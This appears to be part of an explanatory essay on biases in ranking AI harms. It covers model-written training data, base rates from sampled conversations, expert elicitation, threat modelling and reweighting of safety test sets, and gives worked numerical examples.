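None of these studies asked language models the 1978 questions about causes of death. Unlike a question about extinction, those questions have known answers. But a model could give the right number for diabetes by recalling it from official mortality tables, which wouldn't show how it estimates harms that have no table.

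Withholding information from a model can show what its estimates depend on. Lorenz and Fritz asked models to predict how well various AI agents had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the scores of the other agents. With full information, the predictions of the two leading models correlated with the true scores at 0.91 or higher on all three sets. When the names of the agents and tasks were hidden, the predictions became useless on two of the sets. Revealing the agents' names produced most of the improvement.

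The models evidently relied on information about those agents from their training data. Two of the three sets came out after the leading models' training data ended, so the models weren't simply looking up the answers. But a model can be very accurate about agents covered in its training data and still be of little use for an unfamiliar one. A new AI harm may be more like the unfamiliar agent.

To test a language model on causes of death, researchers could first ask it for the official figures, which would measure recall. They could then ask it to describe 100 Americans, chosen at random, who died last year, and count the causes. If the model gave the correct figure for heart disease but filled its list with murders and plane crashes, it would be recalling the statistics without applying them to its descriptions. The researchers could compare the list both with real deaths and with how often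 each cause appears in the training text, as Schwöbel and colleagues did with countries.

To test judgement without any help from recall, they could invent a town. Suppose its newspaper reports every homicide but only one in fifty deaths from diabetes, and the model learns this before it reads a year of the paper. It finds 20 reports of homicide and 4 of diabetes. Allowing for the missing reports gives:

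homicides: 20 × 1 = 20
diabetes deaths: 4 × 50 = 200

A model that estimated deaths from the number of mentions would put homicide deaths at five times diabetes deaths, when they are actually one tenth. Pachur suspects that people discount unreliable sources in roughly this way. Researchers could make the test harder by not telling the model how the newspaper chooses its stories. That would be closer to the situation of someone reading about AI harms.

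The wording of the harms would also need attention. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that systems built on language models judged the plausibility of events inconsistently across levels of generality. A model might therefore give "a chatbot gives a child an adult dose" and "a chatbot gives inaccurate information" ratings that can't both be right. People make a related mistake when a category is split into parts.

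### Model-written data and the next model

Skews in a model's output can end up in the training data of later models. Schwöbel and colleagues raise this concern about skews involving countries, because generated text goes back onto the internet, where it may be collected for training. Developers can also reuse model output deliberately, by having a model write the test questions or label the answers.

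Suppose the chatbot team asks a model for 1,000 dangerous requests, and it writes hundreds about weapons and hardly any about medicines. The team tests its chatbot on them and trains it on the failures. The new chatbot gets better at refusing requests about weapons, but nobody has checked the medicine doses it gives. If the team then uses that chatbot to write the next 1,000 requests, the same gap may appear again, and two rounds of test results will suggest that medicines aren't a problem.

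Labels can also pass on distortions. If a model trained on false alarms about fireworks is later used to label data, it will repeat those false alarms, and the labels will look reliable because the two models agree.

How far the skew grows depends on how much of the data comes from models. If *m* is the share that a model writes, the share of examples about weapons in the next dataset is:

new share = (1 − *m*) × share in people's examples + *m* × share in the model's examples

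The table uses invented numbers. In it, people write about weapons and medicines equally often. The odds that a model's example is about weapons are 1.5 times the odds in its training data, so if half its training examples are about weapons, 60% of the examples it writes will be.

| Generation | All examples from the previous model | 20% from the previous model, 80% from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
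| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 52.5% |

When models learn mostly from human examples, the share of examples about weapons rises slightly and then levels off. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, weapons come to dominate the examples. A developer's safety labels may come from earlier models in this way even if most of its other training text comes from people.

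The calculation may overstate the danger because it assumes that every generation adds the same skew. In the retelling experiments, ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first summary and then repeated a fairly stable version. However, those experiments tested repeated summaries by one model, not a series of models trained on each other's output.

Models that rate cybersecurity risks lower than professionals do might instead label too few dangerous answers as harmful, and pass that leniency on. Replacing the model with human annotators wouldn't necessarily help, since the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues agreed with experts less closely than language models did.

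A developer could check for such drift by comparing model-written tests with real users' requests in each generation. If weapons made up a growing share of the tests but not of the requests, the tests would be moving away from actual use.

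## Which corrections work when people are asked to rank harms?

Telling people about their bias toward memorable and widely reported dangers doesn't seem to help. Changing the question or giving people figures is more promising, but researchers have tested few of these corrections on AI harms and haven't shown that any makes the rankings more accurate.

The best evidence about warnings comes from the 1978 study of causes of death, in which Lichtenstein and colleagues tried twice to correct people's errors. First they had 52 students compare 31 pairs of causes, most of which earlier participants had badly misjudged. Thirty read a warning that people overrate deaths that are easy to imagine, easy to remember or heavily publicised, and that they should try to avoid this error. The warned students chose correctly more often than both the unwarned students and the earlier participants on 10 pairs,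 but the unwarned students did best on 12. Where the warning seemed to help, the improvement was small. For example, stroke killed about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the earlier participants put the ratio at 106 to 1 and the warned students put it at 135 to 1.

The second attempt gave people much more help. Another 56 students saw 19 pairs, each with the average answer from earlier participants. They knew that all the answers were badly wrong, and their task was to improve them. They also saw three worked examples with the correct ratios, and about half of them read an explanation of the bias. On the average pair, 53.8% of the students who read the explanation got closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% of the others. Both groups did little better than if they had tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each answer.

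A warning probably fails because it doesn't tell people which of their estimates are wrong, or by how much. A student who distrusts her first guess about tornadoes still has no better estimate to use.

Other remedies change the question, the information or the procedure. The table shows how much evidence there is for each.

| Remedy | Evidence from other subjects | Tested on AI harm priorities? |
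| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying base rates | Indirect | No |
| Rating frequency, severity and preventability separately | Some, for numerical estimates | Partly |
| Going through a complete list | Experiments with fault trees | Partly, with no comparison group |
| Asking about people's own circles | Studies of causes of death | No |
| Deliberation with balanced briefing | Polls on public policy | No, apart from a survey at one event |
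| Structured expert elicitation | Long use in fields such as nuclear power | Used, but with no comparison group |
| Threat modelling | Long use in cybersecurity | No |

### Supplying base rates

The simplest remedy is to print each harm's base rate next to its name, for example as the number of cases per million conversations. Giving figures for only a few harms is not enough. In the 1978 experiment, giving students the correct ratios for three pairs didn't help them with the other 19, and in the same study a higher reference figure raised most estimates but barely changed their order.

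Even a few known base rates can serve as markers on a scale. Someone who knows roughly how common two familiar harms are can decide whether a third belongs above, below or between them. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who took this idea from earlier work by Selvidge, warned that the markers must be events that people already rank correctly. Tornadoes and asthma would make bad markers, because most students ranked them in the wrong order.

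### Sampling real use

A developer can estimate some base rates by having experts check a random sample of real conversations. The sample has to be random because complaints and news reports overrepresent the harms that people notice.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the figure amounts to over a million people a week, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) pointed out. A much-reported harm can also be common in absolute numbers, and someone wary of the availability heuristic might have missed this and dismissed the danger as media alarm, because suicides among chatbot users had received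 a lot of press coverage by then.

The same share of users, 0.15%, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a much less dramatic problem. Without the figures, few people would have guessed that the two problems were about equally common.

These are rates of risky conversations, not of harm. Many of the people in distress may have received a good answer. In OpenAI's tests, its latest model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so we can't conclude that the model failed 9% of a million people.

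Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 0.10% of users really show signs of suicidal planning, and the detection software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't explain how it sampled the conversations.

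Having people check the messages reduces such errors but takes a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of these, but could easily contain two or nine. To estimate the rate to within about a fifth, checkers would need around 100 cases, so they would have to read about 200,000 private messages.

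### Rating frequency, severity and preventability separately

An organiser can split the question of which harm matters most into three: how often each harm happens, how bad it is and how much of it the developer could prevent. The organiser can then combine the answers in a priority score. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, which found that people estimate quantities better when they break them into parts they know more about. To estimate road deaths, for example, a person could estimate the population, the number of car trips each person takes in a year, and the chance of dying on one trip.

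The largest attempt to rank AI harms shows that the ranking can depend on the question asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of harm. Each expert chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. For harms within their expertise, they also divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked at or near the top on both measures, but overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns and 20th by rated severity.

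Overreliance ranked higher in experts' free choices than in the severity ratings, which we wouldn't expect if free choices simply favoured dramatic harms. Recent news may have made it more salient, since reports of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions increased in 2025. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale missed. Different people answered the two questions, because only specialists rated each harm's severity. The comparison can't show which ranking is better. Small differences in ratings may have had large effects on the ranks, since the five harms rated most severe all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

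The researchers had experts rate each harm again on the assumption that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The change in ratings is an indirect measure of preventability. The estimated chance that competition between AI developers would lead to a catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7%. For the concentration of power in a few hands, it fell only from 18% to 11%. A committee that wanted to prevent as much harm as possible might therefore start with competition, although the estimates are rough and experts may have imagined different efforts.

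Rating each harm separately doesn't remove the effect of vividness. Saeri and colleagues note that people may find it easier to picture a catastrophic security failure than a catastrophic but gradual social change. The method also takes time, since giving 24 harms three ratings each requires 72 answers.

### Going through a complete list

People who rank harms from memory will leave some out, and the fault-tree experiments suggest they will hardly notice. An organiser can have them read a full list and think of examples of each harm before ranking any. Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff found in 1977 that making people work to produce examples of each category partly reduced availability bias. Two or three examples of each harm are probably enough, and asking for a dozen could backfire.

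Saeri and colleagues showed all 24 harms to every expert, but they had no comparison group that named its concerns from memory. Adding such a group would take little effort and would show which harms people forget. A full ranking is harder to get. In a pilot, experts found it artificial to rank harms beyond the top few, so the researchers had them choose three instead.

A listed harm can also get a meaningless rating if the severity scale doesn't cover it. The 24 harms included mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, but the scale covered only harms such as deaths, financial losses and violations of human rights. Experts didn't know how to rate this mistreatment, and the researchers warned readers not to take its low score to mean it was unimportant.

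### Asking about people's own circles

The reanalysis of the studies on causes of death suggests that people's social circles are a better guide than the news to how common each cause of death is. An organiser could therefore ask participants how many people they know who have suffered each harm. This adds only one question per harm, but it may not work better than asking participants to estimate how common each harm is.

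Lichtenstein and colleagues expected people's reports of direct experience to be less biased than their estimates of how often each cause of death occurs, but the reports were less accurate. Reports of knowing someone who had died from each cause correlated at 0.82 with the true frequencies, while ordinary estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.91. The question about experience was fairly crude, because it separated close friends and relatives from other acquaintances but didn't ask how many had died, so a proper count might be more accurate.

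Answers about AI harms would be useful mainly where victims know what happened to them, which is more likely with fraud than with wrong doses of medicine.

### Deliberation with balanced briefing

Deliberative polling is a more thorough way to inform the public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it at Stanford in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), organisers first poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the poll again.

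Participants' average opinions often change substantially, and they learn facts about the subject. This learning is better evidence that the process corrects mistakes, because opinions can also change for the worse.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. There is no base rate to compare the estimates with, so it is hard to tell whether the audience became better informed or just heard a persuasive speaker. The event wasn't a deliberative poll, but it suggests that whoever prepares a briefing can strongly influence the result. A balanced briefing may be difficult to prepare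 when far more has been published about one harm than about another.

Deliberation seems better suited to the value judgements in a ranking. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how American patients, experts and advocates helped to revise the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Many rounds of feedback produced a formula that weighed ten variables. Kidneys, like a testing budget, are limited, so giving one to somebody means somebody else has to wait. The paper also notes that deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies take a lot of participants' time.

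### Structured expert elicitation

In the Delphi method, which Lorenz and Fritz adapted for language models, experts revise their answers after reading anonymous feedback. Anonymity should reduce the pressure to sound alarmed, but experts may still take others' worry as evidence of danger. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 58 of the 272 experts didn't complete all three.

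In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) to estimate how much a language model would help a criminal group develop malware. They showed cybersecurity experts the hardest test task that a hypothetical model could solve, then asked them to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help. The discussion stage was for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, so the experts didn't have to agree.

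Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build such estimates into a model of a whole type of attack:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 40 groups each make five attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The yearly damage is $40 million. If AI raises the chance of success to 15%, the damage rises to $60 million, and AI is responsible for the extra $20 million. In practice, experts give a range for each figure, and a computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total. Murray and colleagues point out that numerical predictions are easier to check. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses don't change, something in the model is wrong.

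They don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The method could therefore create a new imbalance, because a committee that sees a dollar figure for cyberattacks and none for lost jobs may find the cyberattacks easier to act on.

Structured methods don't guarantee accuracy either. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 harms at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while estimates from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which explains part of the gap. But Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

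### Threat modelling for red teams

Before testing a system, a cybersecurity red team usually writes down who might attack it and the attackers' goals, resources and methods. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams rarely do this rigorously and should start. They recommend basing these attacker profiles on evidence of real attacks and on the system's records, and testing first for the weaknesses that are most dangerous and most likely to be exploited.

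To build a threat model, the chatbot team would have to ask why an attacker would bother with the chatbot. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that researchers who trick models into giving forbidden answers often ignore easier ways to find the same material, such as a web search.

The paper argues from experience in cybersecurity and doesn't test whether threat modelling changes what AI red teams look for. The method also assumes an attacker, which doesn't fit a user such as a father asking about his child's medicine. A team could write a similar profile of him, including details he is likely to leave out, such as the child's weight. Both kinds of profile need specialist writers and frequent updates, and records of real attacks will still miss those that nobody detected.

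### Reweighting a test set

A developer that already has a lopsided test set can correct its overall score without writing new questions, by giving each type of harm a weight:

weight = share of expected harm / share of test questions

Suppose 60% of the questions are about weapons, but the team estimates that weapons account for only 20% of expected harm. Each weapons question gets a weight of 0.20/0.60, or one third. The remaining 40% of questions cover 80% of expected harm, so each gets a weight of 0.80/0.40, or two. (The team should estimate these shares as if the chatbot failed equally often on every type of harm. Otherwise, good safeguards against weapons requests would count twice.)

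The result depends on the 20% estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the team is choosing between two versions of its chatbot. Version A fails 2% of the weapons questions and 10% of the others, while version B fails 8% of the weapons questions and 7% of the others. The table shows their weighted failure rates for different estimates.

| Weapons' share of expected harm | Weight of weapons questions | Weight of other questions | Version A fails | Version B fails |
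| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.17 | 2.25 | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.50 | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| 60% (no reweighting) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.2% | 7.6% |

Version A looks better on the original test set. Version B looks better if weapons make up 20% of expected harm, and version A does if they make up 40%. The two versions tie at a third, so the team only needs to know whether the share is above or below that.

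Reweighting can't make up for missing questions. If the test set has no questions about medicines, reweighting won't reveal that a system gives wrong doses, and if it has only two, a single mistake could change the score a lot.

### Missing figures and the people who supply them

Most of these remedies need figures that may not exist. Murray and colleagues say there is very little data on harm that people can directly link to AI. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about harms without precedents, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime. For a new harm, giving a wide range is more honest than giving a single base rate, even if the range doesn't settle how the harm ranks.

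Records of real use also reveal some harms better than others. Someone who writes about suicide leaves signs that software can search for, but an answer that gives the wrong dose looks like any other, and a woman whose voice a fraudster has cloned may never have used the system. A developer that weighted harms using only its own records would therefore give more weight to those that leave traces in a conversation.

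Whoever chooses the figures also influences the ranking. In the Delphi study, the researchers first planned to count a loss of more than $10 billion as catastrophic. They raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot, partly because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change was sensible, but the lower threshold would have made some financial harms look far more alarming. The final scale also put a loss of $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death, whereas American regulators typically value a life at millions of dollars.

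An AI company that estimates the harm from its own product has an interest in low figures, and a group campaigning against that company may prefer high ones. Publishing the estimates with a table like the one above would at least let outsiders substitute their own figures. Someone who thinks weapons account for 40% of expected harm could then see that the team should have chosen version A.
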